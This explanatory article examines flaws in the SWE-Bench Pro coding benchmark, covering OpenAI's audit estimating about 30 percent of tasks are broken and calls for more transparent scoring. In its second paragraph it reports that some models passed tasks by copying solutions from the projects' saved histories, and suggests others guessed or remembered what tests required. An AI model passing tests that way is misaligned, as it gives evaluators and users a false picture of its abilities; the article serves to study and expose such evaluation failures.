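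In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited those tasks too, and estimates that about 30 percent are broken. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks and human engineers found 249. The faults include tests that are too strict, instructions that are misleading or omit requirements, and tests so lenient that they accept incomplete work.

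If 30 percent of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3 percent of all tasks, the broken tasks it passes must make up at least 10 percent of the total. Lenient tests probably explain some of these passes. For the rest, the model must have worked out, guessed or remembered what the tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' saved histories. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit that classified 15 to 24 percent of the tasks as unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests.

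OpenAI's reviewers distinguished real omissions from gaps that an agent could fill by studying nearby code. This judgement is difficult, and the engineers rejected more tasks than the AI agents did. Even so, the two audits suggest that complete specifications are hard to write. Experts had screened SWE-bench Verified specifically for unclear tasks, but many of the tasks they kept still lacked something their tests required.

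OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every published score should come with a record of how people checked the tasks, any unstated requirements in the tests, and the model's score on the sound tasks alone. OpenAI published its overall findings from both audits but not its verdict on each task, so other researchers can't use its verdicts to remove the broken tasks and recalculate old scores.
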